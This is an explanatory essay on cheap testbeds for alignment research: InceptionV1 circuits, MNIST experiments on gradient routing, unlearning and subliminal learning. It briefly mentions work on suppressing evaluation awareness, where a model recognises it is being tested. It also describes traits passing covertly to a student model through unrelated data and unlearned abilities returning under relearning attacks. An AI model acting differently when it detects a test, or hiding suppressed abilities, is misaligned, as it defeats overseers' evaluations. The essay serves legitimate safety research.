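# Image classifiers, small language models and toy models as cheap testbeds for alignment research

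## The argument for image classifiers as a cheap testbed

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have studied image classifiers mainly as a convenient testbed, meaning a model and task used to develop or check a method rather than studied for their own sake. Most alignment work is ultimately about language models, which are usually far larger. The cheap-testbed argument, as it may be called, is that researchers can develop methods on image classifiers at low cost and then apply them to language models.

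A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, is a = f(w·x + b) for inputs x, weights w and offset b. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights, of which there may be thousands or many billions, in small steps that bring the last layer's outputs closer to the desired ones. In an image classifier, the first inputs are pixel values, and the last layer outputs one score per class.

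Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while blocks of ordinary neurons transform the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Training on next-token prediction adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a text.

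None of this reveals what algorithm the trained weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, which means working out the algorithm from the weights and activations in terms a person can follow. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if, as well as inspecting the network, it supports causal claims by intervening, for example by deleting a component and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

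Researchers in this field look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve at a given angle or a name at the start of a sentence. They also look for circuits, which are sets of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A common obstacle is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated features. A widely held explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A popular tool for separating the features is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions.

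### Three premises

The argument for using image classifiers as a cheap testbed has three premises: they cost much less than any language model worth studying, what researchers learn on them carries over to language models, and nothing closer to a language model is as cheap.

Researchers can make a language model as small as they like, so the premise about cost depends on what counts as "worth studying". It assumes that a language model small enough to cost as little as an image classifier would do nothing interesting enough to analyze.

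The premise about transfer can mean that findings carry over, so that a circuit from one network turns up in another, or only that methods do, so that a technique that works on one network also works on the next. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which independently trained models arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They find fair support for the weak form, while the evidence for the strong form has proved fragile. If only the weak form holds, detailed findings may stay tied to one family of models and one kind of task. The argument for image classifiers as a testbed could still hold, because it only requires methods to transfer. The circuits research programme offers a precedent, since it began on image classifiers and later expanded to language models, but this doesn't show that starting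 with images was necessary.

*Omniscaling to MNIST*, a blog post for alignment researchers, gives a recent and unusually bold version of the transfer premise. It recommends the rule of thumb that a method that will scale up to powerful future systems should also scale down to MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, so an idea that fails there is probably a bad one. A method that passes must still be shown to work on large models. The post also concedes that the rule is false in general. Language models owe much of their effectiveness to the sparse, discrete and varied structure of natural language, which digits lack, so a good method that exploits this structure could fail on MNIST. A negative result on MNIST is therefore strong evidence against a method only when there is some reason to think that the method does not depend on anything peculiar to language.

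The remaining premise, that no testbed closer to the target is equally cheap, often goes unstated. The argument fails without it, even if the other two premises are true, because a researcher with two equally cheap testbeds should normally choose the one closer to the target. The alternatives are language-native testbeds, which take tokens as input, use attention layers and predict the next token, as language models do. They include very small transformers and models trained on simple stories. Even *Omniscaling to MNIST* accepts that other simple datasets will do, and suggests two collections of simple stories for work on small language models. This premise has been challenged the most, and it is the main subject of what follows.

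### Four costs

"Cheap" covers at least four different costs, and a testbed can do well on one and badly on another.

The most obvious cost is the processor time needed to train one model. Anyone who can download a trained model avoids this cost, so it matters mainly to researchers who want to change how training works, rather than those who only want to analyze the result.

Researchers also need to train many models, because they repeat runs with different random seeds to tell a training method's real effect from luck, and they often vary the size of the model or the data too. Small image models make this fast. The code that accompanies *Omniscaling to MNIST* trains 256 digit classifiers, each for ten passes through the data, in 15 seconds on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A commenter on the post objected that most of the processor's work is overhead when networks are this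 small, and that models for somewhat harder datasets still train in seconds. If that is right, shrinking the testbed past a certain point saves almost no time.

Researchers also have to find or write software that can record and alter a network's activations, and find suitable weights to run it on. In *Prisma*, a toolkit for interpreting vision and video models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) credit robust tools and public pre-trained models with helping to drive recent progress on language models. They blame slower progress in vision on a lack of accessible software and weights. An image model can therefore take more work to set up than a language model, even if it needs little compute to train.

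Experiments also take up researchers' time, especially for judging results. After a run that takes seconds, a researcher may spend days looking at pictures to decide whether a neuron responds to dogs' snouts or to fur in general. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic work takes researcher time as well as computation, adds experimental complexity and slows iteration. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and ranks the "interpretability labor bottleneck" as the field's most pressing challenge. Researchers could find circuits by hand in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but the largest models have far too many features for that. One response is to have language models propose and test descriptions of features, and another is to choose a testbed where the researcher already knows the answer.

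### Three kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is what a researcher knows in advance and can check a result against. It may be the right output, the features present, or the mechanism inside the model, and a researcher can know one of these without knowing the others.

Arithmetic is the clearest example of a task with a known right output. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder. Every pair of inputs has exactly one correct answer. In ordinary text, many different words could come next, and nobody knows the correct probability for each. Image classification falls in between. A person can check each picture's label, but the label does not determine what score the network should give to every other class.

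Researchers can list every feature in a dataset if they generate the data themselves. Suppose a researcher invents a few dozen independent features, generates artificial data from them and trains a small network on the data. If a sparse autoencoder then extracts a set of directions from that network, the researcher can compare them with the list and count how many features it found and how many it missed. No such list exists for photographs or text from the internet.

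Knowledge of the internal mechanism is the rarest of the three. Researchers can get it by building the mechanism themselves. In one case, researchers replaced some neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, with artificial curve detectors whose weights they set by hand, so they knew exactly how those neurons detected curves.

For an ordinary image classifier trained on photographs, the labels give only the correct output. Researchers still have to discover its features and mechanisms, just as they do with a language model. They cannot infer the mechanism from good performance because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways. An interpretability method can therefore give a plausible but wrong account of an image classifier, and researchers cannot detect the error from the labels.

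### An early assessment

Nanda gave a sympathetic but unenthusiastic assessment of image work in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of posts from around the start of 2023. The eighth post, *200 COP in MI*, covers image models, and he opens it by warning that his expertise was in language models.

Nanda admired much of the work on image models, including feature visualization, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise a chosen neuron's activation until the picture shows what the neuron responds to. He also admired the work on InceptionV1's curve detectors, where handwritten replacements for the detectors recovered most of the original performance. He singled out neurons in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. One of them responded both to pictures of Donald Trump and to MAGA hats, and others responded to Halloween or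 anime. These results were among the main things that convinced Nanda that reverse-engineering a neural network was possible at all, and he noted how few people had worked on them.

But he also noted that Inception differs from a language model. It takes continuous input rather than discrete text, has no attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) or residual stream, and classifies images rather than generating text.

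Feature visualization relies on changing pixels by tiny amounts. Tokens cannot be changed this way, so the technique Nanda praised first is also one of the harder ones to apply to text. Studying Inception also gives researchers no practice in tracing what an attention head carries from one token to another, because Inception has no attention heads. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat the patches much like tokens, do have attention heads and a residual stream. Nanda listed as an open problem which techniques would still work on them.

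He guessed that, other things being equal, "marginal effort should go towards language models". He wanted to understand a human-level frontier model well enough to help align it, and he thought language models were much more likely than image models to be a core part of such a system. He hedged this guess heavily. He wanted the field to hold a diverse portfolio, he distrusted forecasts about which architectures would matter, and he thought curiosity was a good guide to what to work on. He was most interested in image circuits as evidence on general questions, such as whether the same circuits recur across models and how much work would be wasted if the field's preferred architecture changed.

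Nanda does not consider the cost of training in this comparison. He mentions tooling only in his practical advice. The old library for feature visualization ran on a version of TensorFlow that he told readers not to bother learning, and his own library was optimised for GPT-2-style language models. An earlier post in the same sequence argues for analysing toy language models, so by early 2023 newcomers to the field could already consider these as an alternative to image classifiers.

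That was an early statement, and Nanda's views have since moved further from work like image circuits. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), he wrote that completely reverse-engineering a model "seems basically doomed". He took the evidence to show that models have some understandable high-level structure and, beneath it, a very long tail of niche heuristics. He advised beginners to practise on GPT-2 Small and recommended open language models as defaults. Other researchers still pursue complete understanding, so the question is unsettled, but his change of mind weakens one of the better reasons he had given for studying image circuits.

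In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar view. It praised the choice of a project on suppressing evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The project used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and the stated reason was that this model was one of the best available proxies for future systems. By that standard, a testbed's similarity to future systems matters more than its cost.

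## InceptionV1 and its curve detectors

Google researchers introduced InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, in 2014. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies that neuron with the same weights at every position in the image. It has about 10,000 neurons, counting each one once rather than once per position.

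InceptionV1 became the standard testbed for reverse-engineering neural networks through the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Chris Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI and several collaborators published in the online journal *Distill*. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), made three claims that it called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, and that each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer (a single neuron is the simplest case). The second is that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand. The third, known as universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

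InceptionV1 appealed to the team because its ten thousand neurons, though numerous, are few enough for a group of people to divide up and look at every one. Training costs had little to do with the choice, since the team worked on finished weights. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of the neurons "quite well", with roughly 80% coverage of the early layers. He also named InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate for the first network that anyone understands completely, because of the work the team had already put into it. The model therefore mainly saved researchers' time, partly because they could build on earlier work.

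### Feature visualization

The team mainly used feature visualization to work out what a neuron responds to. This method adjusts an image while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training.

Let a(x) be the activation of a chosen neuron on an image x, represented as a list of pixel values. The gradient ∇a(x) gives the rate at which the activation rises with each pixel's value. The procedure starts from random noise and repeats the step x ← x + η∇a(x), where η is a small step size. Each step slightly increases the neuron's activation.

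Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain that this simple version does not work. It produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the neuron responds strongly but which never occur in real photographs. They did not fully understand why. Part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip or merge positions, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The remedy is regularization, which here means any constraint that pushes the image towards a more natural structure. In its simplest form, the procedure looks for

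x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)],

where R(x) is large for unnatural images and λ sets how much that matters.

One choice for R is the total difference between neighbouring pixels, which penalizes fine noise but also real edges. Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A stronger approach uses a second network, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but it can be hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularization methods because the results of earlier versions were hard to recognize.

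For most of their own pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined random transformations with a change of coordinates. They described the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, scaled so that fine detail did not dominate the gradient, and separated the colour channels in a similar way. They took 2,560 steps, each time moving the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and moving it again by up to 8 pixels. Anyone trying the method on a new model will probably need to spend some time on settings like these.

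Feature visualization helps to separate what causes a neuron to fire from what is merely often present when it fires. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from InceptionV1. The image that feature visualization produces for one neuron shows a curve, and everything in that image is there because it raised the neuron's activation. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate the same neuron show clocks, so a researcher with only the photographs might mistake it for a clock detector.

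Optimized images can also be misleading. For another neuron, the basic method produced an image resembling the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then added a term that rewarded a set of images for differing from one another. Some of the resulting images had no eyes, but they all shared the texture of fur. A search through real photographs broadly confirmed that the neuron responds to this texture, and also found a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate it. Researchers therefore need to use optimized and real images together.

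### The curve circuit

Cammarata and his co-authors chose to study curve detectors closely because they are only a little more complex than edge detectors, which nearly everyone agrees exist. Artificial curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are in an early enough layer that a person can trace every connection back to the pixels.

The family they studied has ten neurons, all in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at one preferred angle, largely regardless of colour, brightness or texture. As a curve rotates away from that angle, the neuron's activation falls and the next neuron's rises. Together the ten cover most of the circle. Other neurons, which the team called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two quite different angles and partly fill the gaps.

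To check that one of these neurons detects curves, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest activations came almost entirely from images with a suitable curve. Weak activations were far more common and less clearly tied to curves. Images he had labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise, and a closer look did show faint curves in many of the images he had marked as unrelated. This explanation is reasonable, but a sceptic would need more evidence than the 55% figure.

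Drawn curves gave cleaner evidence, and the best of them raised a curve detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. The same experiments also showed a weakness, in that barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could move the activation by several standard deviations.

The weights show how the curve detectors work. In the earliest layers, neurons called Gabor filters respond to edges at particular angles. The next layers combine these into detectors for short lines, and then for longer lines and small curves. The detectors in mixed3b combine the lines and small curves into larger curves. A 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects a small-curve detector to a large-curve detector. When both prefer the same angle, the positive weights in this grid trace the shape of the larger curve. The large-curve detector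 therefore adds up evidence for small curves running in the right direction at each point along its preferred curve. Small curves facing the opposite way have negative weights and reduce the total.

The grids for a detector that prefers a different angle look much the same, only rotated. *Distill* called this equivariance. Someone who understands one detector more or less understands the others. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, estimated that the circuit has about 50,000 parameters and that equivariance reduces what must be understood by a factor of about 50. On those figures, about a thousand parameters' worth of distinct structure remains, which is a lot to explain but manageable for a person.

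In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested the explanation by building the circuit from scratch, using a short Python program to set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers. Shah reports that the person who chose these weights did so without looking at the original ones. On drawn curves, the artificial detectors responded much like the natural ones over a range of angles and radii.

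Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI* that the handwritten version recovered most of the performance, but Shah notes that, unlike the original, it was not robust to colours and textures. *Zoom In* also mentions many smaller weights in the natural circuit whose role the team did not understand, and some of these may well supply the missing robustness. Two years after *Curve Circuits*, Nanda still listed as an open problem how much performance a better handwritten version, such as one that included colour, could recover. The experiment shows that the team had found the main algorithm, but not that they had found everything the 50,000 parameters do.

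Understanding the curve family also took months, though the team had expected it to take a week. They pointed out that the basic function of a neuron family is usually clear at a glance, and that they spent the months on proof and detail. But a method that has to be trusted in a new setting needs that kind of proof, so any estimate of the time this testbed requires should include those months.

### Missing detectors

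Many of InceptionV1's neurons were hard to analyze this way because they were polysemantic. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so nobody can interpret it just by looking at it.

One circuit suggested why some neurons respond to unrelated things. In a middle layer, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars by combining wheels at the bottom with windows at the top. In the next layer, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, rather than keeping a separate car detector. *Zoom In* called this superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. This interpretation was based on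 a few examples, and the mathematics came later, with toy models.

In 2023, researchers working on language models began to separate such mixtures with sparse autoencoders. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, brought the method back to the original vision testbed. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,

where b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction in the learned dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which that feature is present. Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, using a total of five billion activations for each, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the number of neurons they described.

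Some of the autoencoder features matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles that no single neuron covered. The layer already contained this information, spread over neurons that seemed to detect other things. Gorton also decomposed a double curve detector, mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and one leftover double detector. When she trained new autoencoders with a stronger penalty on the total activation of the features, the leftover feature weakened and the two ordinary ones grew stronger. This suggests that the leftover was at least partly a flaw in the autoencoder.

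Gorton called the paper a very early report and offered its results as examples, without systematically testing how typical they were. The results are still useful for judging the testbed. The curve neurons are probably the best-studied in InceptionV1, so she could use them to check a new method, since an autoencoder that missed them would have been suspect. Few neurons in ordinary language models had been documented in this much detail.

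The most recent work changes the picture again. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, question whether a single direction is the right unit at all. Their method replaces each direction in the dictionary with a block of several directions, so that

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g,

where D_g is a block and z_g is a short list of coordinates within it. Only a few blocks are active at once. The length of z_g measures how strongly a concept is present, while its position within the block can say which version of the concept it is. For a curve, that would include the angle.

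They first tested the method on artificial data built from known shapes such as circles and spheres. It recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each component, while a standard sparse autoencoder recovered about 53% because it broke the shapes into fragments. Applied to InceptionV1, the method showed the curve neurons all reading from one continuous curve manifold, a smooth surface in the space of activations. If this is right, the ten neurons are something like ten marks on a dial, and Gorton's additional detectors are further marks on the same dial. It would then make little sense to ask how many curve detectors InceptionV1 has. *Zoom In*'s claim that features are directions, for which curve detectors were the most persuasive example, would also need revising.

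### What carried over to language models

A lot of the work on InceptionV1 proved useful for language models, but what carried over was mostly concepts.

Researchers now routinely describe language models in terms of features and circuits. They found polysemantic neurons in these models too, and the superposition hypothesis became the usual explanation and the main reason for building sparse autoencoders. None of these ideas applies only to images. Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the network, whatever its architecture. In a simple example from Olah's slides, the team removed a detector for right-facing animal heads, and the network then misclassified animals facing right.

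The detailed findings have generalized much less. *Zoom In* reported curve detectors in three other convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but described its evidence for universality as anecdotal. Later, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a circuit in a vision transformer that builds curve detectors out of line detectors, much as InceptionV1 does. This is better evidence because the architecture is so different. But all of these networks process images. A text model has no curves to detect, and nothing found in mixed3b predicts which circuits it will contain.

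Feature visualization has not become a main tool for language models, because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted in tiny steps. Researchers rely much more on collecting texts that activate a feature. The same kind of evidence, drawn from images, made a curve detector look like a clock detector. To make such evidence more reliable, Gorton sampled images from ten levels of activation instead of looking only at the strongest, citing work on misleading top examples in BERT, an early language model from Google.

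The other tool that did not carry over to transformers was reading convolution weights directly. In InceptionV1, the 5-by-5 grid of weights between two neurons is the same for every image and is arranged spatially, so a person can see the shape of a curve in it. A transformer has no such grid. Its attention layers recalculate for each text how much information moves from one position to another. The weights show what kinds of movement are possible, but a researcher also has to look at particular inputs to find out what actually moved.

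The residual stream, a running total shared by all of a transformer's layers, causes a separate difficulty. To explain a neuron in InceptionV1, the Circuits team could label each neuron in the layer below with a picture, then read the connecting weights almost like a line of code. In a transformer, an early component can act directly on a late one through the stream, so there are many more possible connections to consider. The stream's individual coordinates are also not neurons, so there is no ready-made list of units to label.

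Equivariance may be another advantage peculiar to images. The curve circuit's 50,000 parameters were manageable largely because the same circuit recurred at different angles. Text does not rotate, and Shah wondered in 2021 what equivariance in natural language would look like, or whether it was specific to vision. If language models have no symmetry that saves as much work, the curve circuit gives too optimistic an idea of how large a circuit people can understand by hand. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an interview from the same year, Olah acknowledged that the largest carefully understood circuit had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was optimistic about closing the gap, partly because of recurring patterns such as equivariance.

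So the premise about transfer holds for InceptionV1 in a fairly weak form. Work on InceptionV1 made a large contribution by supplying concepts that turned out to apply to language models. But those concepts are now known, so further work on InceptionV1 has to be justified by what it can still add. Since 2023, the clearest example of a method moving between the two fields has been the sparse autoencoder, which went from language models to images. Block-based methods are not clearly an example of transfer the other way, since Fel and colleagues note that language-model researchers have also begun to move beyond single directions.

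## Handwritten digits in recent alignment research

*Omniscaling to MNIST* makes the strongest recent case for a small vision testbed, and that case concerns training methods rather than the reverse-engineering of finished networks. The post, which Alex Cloud published on 8 November 2025, recommends trying new methods on handwritten digits. Cloud works on alignment at Anthropic, according to *Alex Cloud*, his profile page from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. MNIST consists of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels.

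Cloud first argues that faster experiments let researchers search more widely, since they can think of far more plausible alignment methods than they have time to explore. He trained 256 classifiers in 15 seconds, or about 171 passes through the data per second. At that rate a researcher can try an idea, see it fail and try a variant within minutes.

Cloud's second argument is that testing on digits helps filter out methods that work only because of incidental properties of today's language models. Such methods may stop working if future systems have a different design. A method that also works on a tiny digit network is less likely to depend on those properties. He grants that this matters less if powerful AI comes from scaling up language models, since today's models would then be good evidence about future ones.

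Cloud also notes that experiments on MNIST helped establish convolutional networks, the Adam optimizer (a standard rule for updating weights) and several other basic tools of deep learning. But he concedes in *Omniscaling to MNIST* that many of the field's foundational results now look irrelevant to understanding language models. His own work is better evidence. When he wrote the post, he had been a core contributor to three AI safety projects, all of which paired a digit experiment with experiments on language models. Three projects are too few, though, to show how often digit experiments give misleading results.

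### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets the researcher decide which parts of a network learn from which training examples, whereas ordinary training lets every example change every part. The aim is to confine a capability, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses, to a known region that developers can later delete. The team had a first positive result on MNIST within hours of having the idea.

The method modifies backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards from the loss (the measure of error) to find how each part of the network should change. Let D(v) be the learning signal that reaches a unit v, and let u range over the units that v feeds into. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, compute

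D(v) = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ D(u) ∂u/∂v,

where the researcher sets the factor αᵥᵤ separately for each training example. If every factor is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A factor of 0 blocks the signal on that connection, so the example cannot change earlier weights through it. The factors affect only learning, and the network computes its outputs as usual.

The digit experiment used an autoencoder rather than a classifier. The network's encoder compresses each image into 32 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. The team routed digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the other 16. They also added penalties, chiefly one on the total size of the 32 numbers, which discourages the encoder from storing unnecessary information.

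To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone, without letting it influence the encoder. If that half still contained information about a 3, the decoder should have been able to use it. The table gives this decoder's average error per pixel for several ways of training the autoencoder.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
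|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, a separate main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing or penalties, trained on 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Size penalty, no routing, trained on 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and penalties together, the decoder reproduced 5 to 9 well and produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The main decoder, which used all 32 numbers, could still reconstruct every digit. Neither routing nor the penalties achieved this split alone. An encoder trained only on 5 to 9 still preserved enough detail to reconstruct a 3, presumably because the digits share many strokes. This makes the successful split more impressive, but it also makes digits an awkward test case for this kind of separation.

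Cloud and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the separation of digits "unnatural" and noting that the striking pictures depend on heavy penalties and on details such as not rotating the training images. But the numerical difference between the groups appeared across a wide range of settings. They also repeated the experiment with a convolutional classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The split appeared again, but accuracy fell significantly.

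The work on MNIST showed that routing can make parts of a network specialize, even when the researcher doesn't know what algorithm the network uses. This convinced the team to spend months on the method. The results did not show why anyone should prefer routing to the obvious alternative of deleting the unwanted data before training.

The answer came mostly from language models. In a transformer with 303 million parameters, the team routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. After training, that coordinate was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. They call this absorption: once a region has learned something useful from a few labelled examples, the model also relies on it for related examples and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. Routing could therefore beat data filtering when labels were incomplete,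 as it did on a small model trained on children's stories.

They then routed 20 virology-related words in a 700-million-parameter model and deleted the region that had learned from them. After some repair training and a brief attempt to restore the lost knowledge, loss was 0.182 higher than before on texts about hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Digits could have been used for a test with incomplete labels, but they aren't related to each other the way California and Sacramento are.

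### Unlearning and distillation

Unlearning means training a model to lose some knowledge or ability. The usual problem is that the ability comes back after a little further training, which suggests that the model had only stopped showing it. Cloud's second project examined whether any amount of training on a model's outputs could solve this problem.

Suppose a developer could train the model to give exactly the same outputs as an oracle, a model that had never seen the unwanted data. This perfect behaviour would not be enough if the trained model still relearned the unwanted ability faster than the oracle.

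Leni Shor and Alex Infanger first tried unlearning on digits. In their initial version, the model was supposed to keep 0 and 1 and forget 2 to 9. They trained a classifier that knew all ten digits to match the outputs of an oracle that had seen only the digits to be kept. The two models then gave almost equal outputs on both groups of digits, but the matched classifier relearned the forgotten digits much more easily than either the oracle or a network with random weights. Shor and Infanger concluded that probably no pattern of outputs on the two groups could guarantee real forgetting.

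A tiny testbed suits this kind of result because a single clear counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, in this case that matching the right outputs is sufficient. But a counterexample in a digit classifier doesn't show how large the problem is in a language model.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) answered that question with language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, which mentions MNIST only in its author credits. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text. Its oracle was trained only on the English text. The researchers trained the bilingual model to match the oracle, then trained it on Korean again for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates to find the most effective attack. The matched model quickly recovered its Korean. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the model was meant to keep addition and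 subtraction but forget multiplication and division.

They also trained a randomly initialized model to match the same oracle, and it relearned about as slowly as the oracle did. The outputs were the same in both cases, so the difference in relearning speed came from the starting weights. This suggested a remedy based on distillation, in which one model, the student, is trained to imitate another, the teacher. If the teacher has been through ordinary unlearning and the student starts from random weights, the student learns the teacher's behavior without inheriting the abilities that unlearning only suppressed.

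Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly. They set

θ′ = (1 − m)θ + mβN,

where θ is the weights after ordinary unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and m sets how much of the old network to destroy. They then repaired the damaged model by distillation. On the language and arithmetic tasks, larger values of m gave more durable forgetting but required more repair. At its strongest setting the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

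The trade-off was much less favourable on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with about two billion parameters. At m = 0.25, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 0.55 to 0.49. At m = 0.6, it fell to 0.25, the score expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to too little repair training, since they had the resources for only 0.015% as much text as Google had used originally, and they expect AI companies to do better. They may be right, but no digit experiment would have revealed the problem, because a digit classifier takes so little compute that anyone can retrain it completely.

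The team saved time by first testing its reasoning on MNIST, which gave quick results. Pre-training the language and arithmetic models took two to three days on data-centre processors.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from its teacher through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the original experiments in 2025. A language model instructed to love a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers, and another copy of the model, after training on those numbers, began to name the same animal as its favourite. The team built a version with handwritten digits to test whether the effect was specific to language models or a general property of neural networks.

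The digit network has ten ordinary outputs, one per digit, and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten ordinary outputs, but its extra outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns only to reproduce the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training data contains no digits or labels. The researchers then test how well its ten ordinary outputs classify real digits.

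In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the teacher and student each trained for five passes. The students classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%, so being able to run a hundred seeds makes a real difference on this testbed.

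A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its extra outputs then change by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J records how each extra output depends on each weight. A student at the same starting point that takes one small step to reduce the squared difference moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two movements is

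Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. If the teacher's own movement was one step towards better classification, the student's step will also improve classification, or at worst leave it unchanged to a first approximation. With different starting weights, the student would have a different J and the argument would fail.

This covers a single step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the direction that would improve the extra outputs with the direction that would improve classification throughout training. The two overlapped on about 78% of steps, but only very slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This tiny overlap produced the student's classification accuracy, which fell to 10.1% when the researchers removed the shared component from each step. The student still learned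 the extra outputs as well as before.

This clean result explains the digit experiment and would be hard to obtain from a large language model, but work from 2026 casts doubt on how much it explains about language models. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student language model acquires the trait by learning a steering vector, a fixed shift in its activations. The researchers tested this explanation on digits by freezing the student's weight matrices and training only its offsets, which can only add fixed shifts. Accuracy stayed near 10%. They concluded that their explanation holds for language models and left the digit case for future work.

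LoRA, a method of fine-tuning a model with fewer computing resources, freezes each original weight matrix and learns a simple correction to it. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning in the open language models they studied was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. This is a further difference from the digit student, which learns with all its weights free to change.

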